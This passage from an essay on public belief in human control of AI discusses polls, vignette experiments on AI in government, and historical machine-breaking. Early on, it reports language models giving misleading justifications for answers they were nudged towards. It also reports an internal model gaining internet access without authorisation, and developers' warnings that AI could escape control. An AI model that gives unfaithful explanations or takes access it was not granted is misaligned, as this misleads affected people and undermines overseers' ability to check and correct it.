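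If a clerk tells a man that he can't have a disability pension because his doctor's letter is out of date, he can send a new one. If nobody can give him a reason, he doesn't know what to correct, and an appeal is a gamble. He lacks even the kind of explanation that a priest could give a medieval villager whose crops had failed. People who experienced this often enough, over loans and school places as well as pensions, might stop believing that anyone could control the results.

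Inexplicable AI decisions would weaken belief in human control only if people cared about those decisions and had no other reason to accept them. People already accept many things without an explanation. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, but patients could see that it helped. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, though defendants can at least see that the trial followed the rules.

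Go has also turned out better than Kissinger feared. He asked whether humans could learn from the machine's moves, and they could. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed decades of professional games and found that human players' decisions improved noticeably after superhuman programs appeared.

Kissinger suggested that a driverless car, if it could answer, might say it didn't know why it had made a choice. Today's chatbots will give a reason for almost anything, but it may not be the real one. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged language models towards particular answers, for instance by showing them sample questions to which the correct answer was always A. The models often gave the answers they were nudged towards but justified them on other grounds. If a pensions office used a system like that, the man with the old doctor's letter might receive a false reason and spend months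 correcting the wrong thing. He would have no more control than if the system had given no reason, but he might believe he had more.

### Warnings from the developers

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems warned publicly that people might lose control of these systems. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model gained internet access without authorisation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also promised that if a new model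 advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones.

A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argue that even an AI with perfectly human values could escape control if it went too far beyond what people can understand. This is close to Kissinger's worry, but it comes from people building the systems.

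Both companies said they could not solve the problem alone. Amodei wants a law letting public agencies or licensed outsiders block the training or release of dangerous models. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successor. OpenAI proposes standards that the companies would agree on among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) notes that OpenAI's essay doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

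Most people can't judge whether AI is under control, so they have to rely on people who seem to know. If developers say that they can't always restrain their own systems, and can't slow down much unless their rivals do, the public may reasonably conclude that nobody is in control. No one appears to have described these disclosures as a cause of lost belief in human control, though they fit Jedlička's account well.

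The same events can also support the conclusion that humans are still in control. People at OpenAI noticed that something had gone wrong and stopped work despite some harm to the company, which is roughly what being in control involves. Similarly, when car makers recall faulty cars, people don't conclude that humans have lost control of cars.

The public may not believe the companies anyway. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, wrote that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Anthropic's finances give another reason for suspicion. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. Warning that a product may become too powerful also advertises its power. But people who distrust the companies'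 warnings will probably distrust their reassurances too.

The response to these warnings may affect belief in human control more than the warnings themselves. If governments or companies agree on limits and the limits hold, people will have another example of success, like the ozone treaty. If the developers have asked for help in public and nothing comes of it, people will have seen an attempt at control fail, which could discourage them more than if nobody had tried.

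### Losing control without noticing, and the reverse

People can be right or wrong about whether they have control, which gives four possibilities. The last three examples in the table are invented.

| | Most people think humans are in control | Most people think humans are not in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans are in control** | Governments ban CFCs, and the ozone layer begins to recover. | Voters think an AI system sets interest rates, but officials at the central bank still set them and often reject its advice. |
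| **Humans are not in control** | Parliament debates the pension rules every year, but nobody can change what the AI system pays. | A new government tries to switch off the AI system that runs the power grid, fails in full view of the public and gives up. |

Control comes in degrees, so many countries would fall between the rows. Deference, dependence and the loss of bargaining power are most likely to lead to the bottom left, where a population has lost control without noticing. Developers' warnings are more likely to lead to the top right, where people still have control but no longer believe they do. Inexplicable decisions could lead to the top right if the system gives no reasons, or to the bottom left if it invents plausible ones.

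An opinion poll can't distinguish a country at the top left from one at the bottom left, because people in both would give the same answers. The only reliable way to test control is to use it. For example, parliament could change a minor pension rule and check whether the payments changed, or the ministry could pay one region's pensions without the system for a month each year.

If the test fails, the country needs to recover real control. It could train people to do the work, keep a second supplier ready and give outsiders the power to inspect the system. A campaign to reassure the public would do harm by reducing the pressure to fix the problem.

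The voters who are wrong about the central bank instead need credible evidence that its officials are still in charge. The bank could publish its officials' votes and list the times they overruled the AI system. New limits on AI would give the officials no new power, though seeing the limits work might reassure people. A minister who announced that humans were still in charge would be right about the bank but wrong about pensions, where the claim would delay the repair.

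Neither mistake is likely to last. People who wrongly think they have no control may stop voting and complaining, and officials who hear no complaints may leave more and more decisions to the AI until the public really has lost control. People who wrongly think they have control will find out that they don't when they try to use it.

### Fast and slow change

Slow change makes it easier to lose control without noticing. If a ministry hands over one task a year, no single year's change looks like a loss of control, but after twenty years few of its staff will remember doing the work themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about slow change, because it gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. That is true only if somebody keeps checking and people can still reverse course when they find something wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*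 counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way to restore it. They could pass that point years before they noticed.

Fast change is easier to notice but harder to correct. Suppose parliament takes two years to pass a law and a supplier replaces its AI system every six months. By the time the law passes, the system will be four versions newer than the one that prompted it. Amodei's proposed waiting periods would narrow this gap a little, but few legislatures can do much in 90 days.

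Speed also makes it easier for people to stop believing in human control while humans still have it. News of an AI incident spreads within a day, but it may take months to show that a repair has worked. If there are several incidents a year, the public may hear about each new failure before learning that anybody fixed the last one. If there were one every few years, people would have time to see investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. Most of them would probably go on believing in human control, as most people go on flying after a plane crash is investigated.

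## What do experiments and polls show about AI and the sense of control?

No government has yet handed its work to AI systems far more capable than people, so researchers have asked people to imagine AI doing a smaller job, such as checking their tax returns. Pollsters have asked what people expect from AI and what they want governments to do about it. People who imagine AI working in a government office tend to feel a loss of control, even if the office works well. There is hardly any evidence about what they would do as a result.

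### A tax office that uses AI

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat a government's use of AI as delegation, which means handing a decision to an agent that acts on one's behalf. Delegating to people causes problems too. A homeowner who hires a builder can't easily tell whether the wiring is safe. Nobody else may be willing to finish the job, and the builder may ignore her complaints.

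Wuttke and colleagues think that AI in government creates the same difficulties, which they group under assessability, dependency and contestability. Assessability is whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Dependency is the government's inability to take the work back, as when a ministry can't pay pensions without its AI system. Contestability is whether citizens can challenge a decision and have it changed. A man who can't find out why the system refused him a pension, and can't get anyone to look at his case again, has problems with both assessability and contestability.

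The researchers feared what they call "failure by success". Faster services would please the public at first, so governments would use AI more widely. People would then become more aware of its drawbacks and feel that they had lost control.

To test this, they recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 1,198 after dropping those who failed two attention checks. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation, but was not random. Each person read three vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary situations). These were about taxes, welfare benefits and bail, the decision whether a defendant can go free until trial. For each topic, the researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions.

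In the "human" version of the tax vignette, officials check returns by hand, and they sometimes make mistakes or take a long time to pay refunds. In the "benefits" version, an AI system checks each return in seconds, refunds arrive much faster and the state saves money. The remaining versions repeat this good news and then add a problem:

- Dependency: the tax office has laid off so many auditors that when the AI makes systematic errors in self-employed people's returns, nobody has the expertise to find the cause.
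- Contestability: officials approve most of the AI's decisions without checking them, the AI also reviews objections first, and a citizen who wants a human to look at the case has to sue.
- Assessability: the manufacturer keeps the system's rules secret, the tax office doesn't fully understand them either, and the machine gives no reasons.

After each vignette, participants rated two statements about control from 1, "strongly disagree", to 7, "strongly agree". The statements, both beginning "In this country", were that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The average of the two ratings measured perceived loss of control. Participants also rated whether they could trust the government to act in citizens' interests and to make quick and good decisions.

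The statement about what "we" are losing comes closer to measuring belief in human control than most survey questions do, because it concerns people as a group. The statement about "my life" is closer to measuring personal control. Neither mentions AI, so a participant who blamed bankers or the civil service for the loss of control could agree with both.

| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
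|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits but hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits but hard to assess | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about any of the problems increased people's perceived loss of control by more than a point and lowered their trust by about half a point, compared with reading the human version. In the dependency version, 81.6% of ratings were on the "losing control" side of the scale, compared with 45.4% in the human version. (Wuttke and colleagues also give 45.4% as the share of people in the human version who wanted the state to use more AI, so one figure may be an error.) Among people who read about a problem, 65.6% to 70.5% wanted less AI in government, depending on the problem.

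Even in the human version, where officials did the work, perceived loss of control averaged slightly above the midpoint of 4. Many of these people already felt they were losing control, so AI can't be the only reason for the feeling.

The study came out as a working paper in May 2025 and doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal since.

### Trust rose while the sense of control fell

The result for AI that simply works well is the most interesting, because it raised both trust in government, by half a point, and perceived loss of control, by about a third of a point. One would normally expect people who trust their government more to feel more in control, as they did in the OECD's survey. A minister who followed only the polls on trust would conclude that the new system was a success and miss that people felt less in control of their government.

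Trust probably rose because participants had just read that AI made refunds quicker, and half of the trust measure covers whether the government makes quick and good decisions. Trust based on results like these resembles what Easton called specific support. The versions with human staff also made the service look bad. The one on welfare described waits of four to six weeks, or several months in a recession. No version described a well-run office staffed by people, so participants may have been responding to the faster service, whoever provided it.

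Better service can't explain why people felt less in control, because if anything it should have made them feel more in control. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI may feel alien because it is impersonal. Their pre-test, with 301 other people, points to a more ordinary explanation, which is that people seem to have worked out part of the dependency problem for themselves. Reading only about the benefits, with no mention of layoffs, raised agreement that the government could no longer function without AI. The increase was 0.81 points on the scale, compared with 1.57 for the dependency version. The inference is reasonable, since people may forget how to do a task by hand if a machine does a month's work in a day.

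The benefits version has a small effect on the sense of control, and the effect is clearer in some areas than others. Perceived loss of control rose by 0.35 points for tax and 0.43 for bail. For welfare it rose by only 0.23, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), although Wuttke and colleagues describe the finding as robust across all three areas. In the welfare case, two of the three problems also did not clearly reduce trust, perhaps because trust was already lowest among people who had read about months of delay.

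These results also partly fit the compensatory control hypothesis. If people who feel powerless lean on the government, trust should rise most where the sense of control falls furthest. Trust did rise as the sense of control fell when the AI worked well. But when the researchers added a problem, people felt much less in control and also trusted the government less. This fits the earlier suggestion that people turn to an authority only when it looks competent and they don't blame it for their loss of control. A government that has let its own experts go would look incompetent, and people would blame it for their loss of control.

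### How much a vignette can prove

The three problems had nearly equal effects, but the experiment can't show whether they matter equally because the texts describing them overlap. The contestability version of the tax vignette also mentions deep staff cuts, and the dependency version says that the AI's decisions may be "non-transparent". A participant who disliked the staff cuts would have reacted to both versions. A government therefore can't use the experiment to decide whether to spend its money on retaining auditors, explaining decisions or hiring people to hear appeals.

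The wording was also strong. In the contestability version, an "anonymous machine" makes the important decisions about people's taxes, and participants were then asked about "anonymous forces". In the dependency version, the authority is "at the mercy of the AI system". Some participants may have done little more than repeat what the text said. They were also told to imagine that their country worked this way, so those who agreed that "we are losing control" may have meant the imaginary country and not the UK. The benefits version contains no such language, which is one reason to take its smaller effect more seriously than the large ones.

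Wuttke and colleagues measured the answers straight after people had read each text, so the effects could have disappeared by the evening. In the experiments on free will, the effect of a similar short message seemed to fade within the hour. Real experience is repeated, so it could have quite different effects that an experiment lasting six and a half minutes can't detect. A family that spent years appealing to a benefits system like the one in the vignette might give up complaining to any part of government, like the mothers on welfare whom Joe Soss studied.

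### When people expect AI to take jobs

AI could also make people feel powerless by making them unnecessary. Drago and Laine had this concern about workers who lose their bargaining power. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) examines the political effects of merely expecting AI to replace workers.

In a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. This held after researchers accounted for attitudes to technology, political views and social background. The survey doesn't show which came first, because people disappointed with politics may also expect the worst from AI.

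The job fears in this survey were mild. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale where 3 was neutral, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. Interviewers collected the answers in April and May 2021 (Tognetti 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Americans at least are now far more worried. Nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to add any, according to Semafor's report on polling by Gallup and Bentley University.

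Granulo and colleagues ran experiments to test whether expecting AI to replace human labour changes political attitudes, using nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others read about one in which it creates jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. The preprint had reported the same pattern in a separate sample of 400 Americans.

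This is better evidence than most in this field, but the researchers compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so the difference between the two groups could be partly due to good news about jobs making people more confident in democracy. ScienceBlog calls the effect in the UK "very large" but gives no number. Even if that is right, the effect is a difference in questionnaire answers, and someone who says she is less willing to join a debate about AI may never have joined one anyway. Few researchers in this area have measured what people do, though Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) included signatures on real online petitions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

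Granulo and colleagues did not measure the sense of control either. AlphaGalileo's summary for journalists, *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, says the study did not examine the psychological mechanism. People may have felt powerless, but they may equally have been angry with politicians for failing to protect workers, or have decided that politics was a poor use of time if they were about to lose their income.

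Lower trust and less willingness to take part look more like withdrawal than revolt. This withdrawal could also reinforce itself, because the people who most feared losing their jobs to AI would be the least likely to press for laws that might protect them. Granulo suggests telling the public that AI's effect on work is not settled and that democratic choices can shape it, which would use belief in human control as a remedy. This might work, but the experiments changed what people expected to happen to jobs and did not test that message. The message would also be honest only where voters could influence the result.

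### Wanting control and believing it is lost

Most poll questions about human control of AI measure only what people want. People can want humans to control AI without believing that humans have lost control of it.

*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, October 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed about human control, which is unusual in American politics. But the word "stays" implies that AI is under human control now, so anyone who thought humans had already lost control would have found it hard to say so.

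In national polls, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI". In March 2026, 74% said no, up from 69% in April 2025. That answer implies that the government could do more, since people rarely criticize a government for not controlling something they think it can't control. Many of the 74% probably still believe in human control and think that the people in charge are failing to exercise it.

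The closest poll question to one about losing control comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% of Americans said AI would have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control". This answer is pessimistic, but it is about AI's future consequences, not the course of society as a whole. A father might think nobody can control what chatbots do to teenagers' friendships and still be confident that voters can change the pension rules. In the same poll, 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to protect public safety.

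If the same people had answered both polls, at least 47% of them (80 + 67 − 100) would have said both that human control of AI is very important and that people won't be able to control AI's consequences. The polls used different samples more than a year apart, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a large share of Americans want human control of AI and don't expect to have it.

Most Americans have little confidence in the institutions that would have to control AI. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop it responsibly. This distrust is not all due to AI, since few Americans trust the federal government on any subject. Democrats were also more sceptical than Republicans about regulation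 of AI while a Republican was president, so some of them may have doubted that particular government rather than governments in general.

The Associated Press interviewed two people whose similar worries about AI rest on different beliefs about control. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated that the president opposed regulation and let companies do as they liked. She evidently thinks somebody could control AI and has chosen not to. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Both might tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, but Stewart's belief gives her a reason to vote for a different candidate, while Theusch may see no point in doing so.

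### Have the events of 2026 changed people's minds?

Polls so far show little sign that news of AI incidents makes people stop believing in human control, even though developers disclosed several incidents during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in a survey of 17–23 February. The Associated Press and NORC reported 64% in October, after OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models.

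The two figures are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost nobody was undecided in the October figures. Among those who gave an opinion, about 75% in Pew's survey thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with about 65% in October. People who would have said "not sure" may have chosen "about right" when they had to pick an answer, so the difference doesn't establish that Americans had become calmer. Someone can also think a technology is moving too fast while feeling certain that humans control it.

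Nearly all of this evidence comes from North America and Europe, and attitudes elsewhere can be very different. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, 89% of people in India and 74% in Indonesia had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Indians may have more faith in their government generally, or they may use words like "trust" more generously, as Gary King's team found when it asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had. But the 67-point gap between India and Greece is hard to explain by word use alone. It suggests that how people feel about controlling AI depends heavily on what they already think of their government. An experiment like the one by Wuttke and colleagues would be especially useful in India or China, but nobody seems to have run one there.

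### What people expect from superhuman AI

The vignettes describe systems that process tax returns or calculate a defendant's risk score. Such software already exists and is far less capable than an AI that could out-think a whole government. A few researchers have asked about more capable systems.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that a majority of Americans believed superhuman AI would be developed. Yet nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The institute wants a pause and so has an interest in that result, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages. Still, expecting superhuman AI doesn't seem to make most people give up on controlling it. They preferred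 control by international scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientists to control by the companies that build AI.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and his co-author Zhang. They randomly assigned Americans to be told either that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive soon or that it was much further off. Those told it would come soon were not significantly more alarmed. They hardly changed their expectations about their own work and did not demand new policies.

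This seems to conflict with the result from Granulo and colleagues, whose participants reacted to a similarly short text. But Granulo's participants read about what AI would do to jobs, while Menon's read about when it would come, and a date may seem abstract to someone who can't picture what will happen then. Menon's participants may also not have believed the early dates, since in early 2024 most people's experience of AI was a chatbot that made obvious mistakes.

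If Menon's result still holds, announcements that superhuman AI is close will do little by themselves to weaken belief in human control. People would be more likely to lose that belief after dealing with such a system and failing to get a decision changed. But Menon asked about jobs and policy, so even this experiment doesn't show how people would feel about their ability to steer a society that contained such a system.

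## Have machines that displaced people led to unrest or to apathy?

People who report feeling less control may not act on it. But machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, so there is a record of how people responded. In the early nineteenth century, some English workers smashed the machines. Europeans and Americans who have lost out to industrial robots have mostly stayed peaceful, but some have voted differently. AI has replaced few people so far, and most of the evidence about how people will react is recent and limited.

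### The Luddites

In March 1811 stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began to smash knitting frames, and they soon claimed to act for a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers attacked shearing machines, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills that used power looms. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, note that the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's army in the Peninsular War in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

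Lost income explains a good deal of this. Frey and colleagues cite estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14% and people worked longer hours. Handloom weavers did much worse, and their earnings eventually fell to bare subsistence. Food was also expensive in 1811 and 1812, and the war had closed export markets.

But besides losing money, the Luddites had lost influence over their trades. Nottinghamshire's knitters complained that employers were making shoddy stockings on wide frames and hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. They were hardly objecting to a new invention, since the knitting frame was more than 200 years old. In several places they broke only the frames of employers who underpaid. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

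Many Luddites had tried legal methods first. Yorkshire's cloth finishers had asked Parliament to enforce old laws restricting machinery, but it repealed them in 1809. Trade unions were illegal. In 1812 the knitters got a bill to regulate their trade through the House of Commons, but the Lords rejected it. This fits what Tausch and colleagues found about people who think permitted protest is useless, except that the Luddites plainly did not think their group was powerless. They thought Parliament would not listen, but that organised machine-breaking might still get results.

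### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The next large wave of machine-breaking is much better documented. It began in August 1830, when farm labourers in Kent started destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Within months there were riots, arson attacks and threatening letters signed "Captain Swing" across much of England. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

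Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. To locate the machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6% in those with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with one.

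This comparison could understate the effect of the machines if farmers avoided buying them where labourers were already angry. It could overstate the effect if something else, such as a harsh landlord, brought both machines and riots to the same village. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to isolate the effect of the machines. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil therefore had more machines for a reason unrelated to the mood of their labourers, and they had not been more riotous before 1830.

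Using only the differences in machine numbers that came from the soil, they estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That is surprisingly high, since the average parish had about 0.3 riots and the simpler comparisons gave less than 0.4 per machine. The estimate is probably so high partly because the newspapers recorded so few machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the records missed about the same share everywhere, each machine in use would account for roughly 0.7 extra riots, which is still a large effect for one machine.

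The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on smaller groups of parishes.

"Rage Against the Machines" found that threshing machines led to less rioting in English parishes near factory towns and more where enclosure had taken away common land. Caprettini and Voth interpret both findings as evidence about livelihoods. A labourer near a factory town could find other work, while a labourer with no cow had no other support when he lost the threshing work. Voth told the American Economic Association that tensions were bound to erupt without a robust welfare system to support the people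 affected. But a man who can leave for Norwich or live partly off his own animals also has more control over his life than a man who depends on one farmer for everything. The parish data can't separate the effect of losing income from the effect of losing independence, because labourers lost both at the same time.

The timing of the riots is harder to explain by income alone. Threshing machines had been spreading for about twenty years, and labourers had been poor for longer. The summer of 1830 was wet and the harvest poor, but news had also arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Parishes nearer to Elham, the Kent village where the riots began, had more riots, as Granovetter's model would predict if each village joined after seeing its neighbours succeed. Hardship gave labourers a reason to riot, but the timing may have depended on a growing belief that riots worked.

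The belief was partly right. Many farmers stopped using the machines for years, even though the courts passed 252 death sentences, carried out only 19 of them, and transported hundreds of people to Australia. Hobsbawm and his fellow historian George Rudé judged that the farm labourers had been more effective than the Luddites.

### Industrial robots and the radical right

Nobody has organised a comparable campaign against industrial robots, although thousands of factories use them. Economists and political scientists have instead looked for the robots' effects in election results.

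In *We Were The Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each region's exposure to robots by which industries it had specialised in before robots arrived and how quickly those industries then adopted them. A region that built cars would be far more exposed than one that relied on tourism. Because a local boom or slump could affect both robot purchases and votes, they used the pace of robot installation in other countries to isolate the part of robot adoption driven by technology.

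A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between regions, raised the radical right's share of the vote by 1.8 percentage points. This effect is substantial, since these parties averaged 5.7%. Left-wing parties, which usually promise more help for people who lose their jobs, gained nothing.

Anelli and colleagues also estimated the exposure of about 98,000 voters to robots. They predicted what job a person of each voter's age, sex and education would have held in the same region before the robots came, because someone who would once have worked in a car plant may now deliver parcels or be unemployed. They then combined this prediction with how easily machines could do that job and how fast the country was installing robots. A typical increase in this measure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 points when they used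 workers' own opinions instead of experts' to judge the threat to each job.

This study comes closer than the others to addressing whether people were reacting to lost income or lost control, and it found signs of both. More exposed people were less likely to have a permanent contract and more likely to say that their household income was insufficient. They were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident in their ability to take part in politics. The researchers suggest that radical-right parties appeal to such voters partly by promising to take back control of the country from impersonal forces such as world trade and technology, which is close to an appeal to belief in human control. But the study doesn't show how much of the vote came from each cause, and the two are hard to separate because losing a steady job can also quickly reduce a person's confidence.

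Dislike of immigrants or of cultural change could also have influenced these voters. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) still found the same result in a later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. They also found that automation interacted with these other causes, so a voter might blame foreigners for a job lost to a robot.

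### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey and colleagues applied a similar method to the 2016 American presidential election. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and calculated how exposed each was to new robots between 2011 and 2015. For example, if a tenth of an area's workers make cars and the rest work in industries with no robots, then five new robots per thousand workers in the national car industry raise the area's exposure by a tenth of five, or 0.5.

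In the preferred estimate, each extra unit of exposure to robots raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by 1.3 percentage points between 2012 and 2016. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure would therefore have moved towards Trump by about 0.9 points more than a county at the 25th percentile. The average county moved by 5.9 points, so robots explain at most a small part of the shift.

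A small effect can decide a close election. Frey and colleagues calculate that Michigan would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had risen by 10% less, and that Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have followed if it had hardly risen at all, making her president. This last step deserves little weight, because it has Clinton winning Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point and assumes that nothing else about the economy or the campaign would have changed. When they used European robot adoption to test whether robots were the cause and accounted for all their other factors, the estimate became too imprecise to show any effect.

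The study can't show whether lost control or lost income moved these voters, because it compares places and has no data on what people believed. Trump barely mentioned automation, but he promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing. That promise might have appealed to voters because of the wages, the status that came with the jobs, or the prospect that someone would finally do something.

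People who vote for a radical party still accept that elections can change what happens, even if the party then attacks courts or the press. But neither study is well suited to finding people who gave up. Anelli and colleagues' individual results cover only people who reported which party they had voted for, and the American study uses shares of the votes cast. Other survey research suggests that workers whose jobs machines could easily do are also less likely to vote at all. If so, most of this literature relies on figures that leave out some of the workers most exposed to automation.

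### Political messages about AI

If AI threatened jobs in the same way, one would expect politicians to compete for the votes of worried people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether politicians would gain much by doing so. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most were pessimistic, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

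The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, and the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement said the future was uncertain and promised some of each. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org, a real petition website. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the difference from that group in percentage points.

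| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less ready to act, but their results support this for only two of the three statements. The pessimistic statement didn't make people less likely to sign. It made more people want the government to act, but didn't make them more willing to act themselves.

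This result could have explanations other than apathy. The optimistic statement may have convinced some people that there was no need for a petition. The balanced one may have left people unsure what to ask for, since the fall in willingness came mainly from those who had no clear view of AI to begin with. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone felt less in control. The differences in policy views had disappeared when they questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later.

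The gap between what people said and what they did was larger. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% actually signed. Some of those who said they would sign but didn't probably meant it and didn't want to visit another website after a long survey. Still, signing an online petition is one of the easiest political acts. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, so the most active people were not especially extreme. The researchers could not link signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows an effect on stated willingness to sign but cannot show whether the statements affected actual signing.

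The paper also cites earlier research in which promises to protect workers from AI and automation won candidates less support than promises to protect them from offshoring. Hirschman's argument about blame may help explain this. When a company moves a factory to Mexico, voters can name the executives who decided it, but a new version of a computer program seems to arrive without anyone having decided on it.

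### Using AI and moving left

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied the effects of working with AI rather than reading about it. They asked 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all with ChatGPT accounts, to do three office tasks: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They randomly assigned about half of them to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it.

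People who had watched a machine do their work were no more likely than the others to expect to lose their jobs. They were also more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them, and 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Yet they became more supportive of government-funded training and described themselves as more left-wing.

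Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people felt safe themselves but worried about others who might lose out. If so, the experiment shows sympathy among people who had lost neither income nor control. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. They also doubt that half an hour with a chatbot changed anyone's basic politics. The question about left and right came after the questions about social policy, so people who had just asked for more public spending may have wanted to sound consistent.

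These results seem quite different from those of Wuttke and colleagues, whose participants felt less in control when they imagined AI in a tax office. But the two groups were in different positions, since somebody who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email decides what to ask and can ignore the answer, while a taxpayer can't ignore the tax office. Most of the British participants also had little experience of ChatGPT. Only 30% used it at least once a week and 23% never did, and the main results were similar when the frequent users were excluded. The experiment took place in July 2023 with a much weaker system than today's, so its reassuring results may no longer hold.

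### Strikes, data centres and attacks

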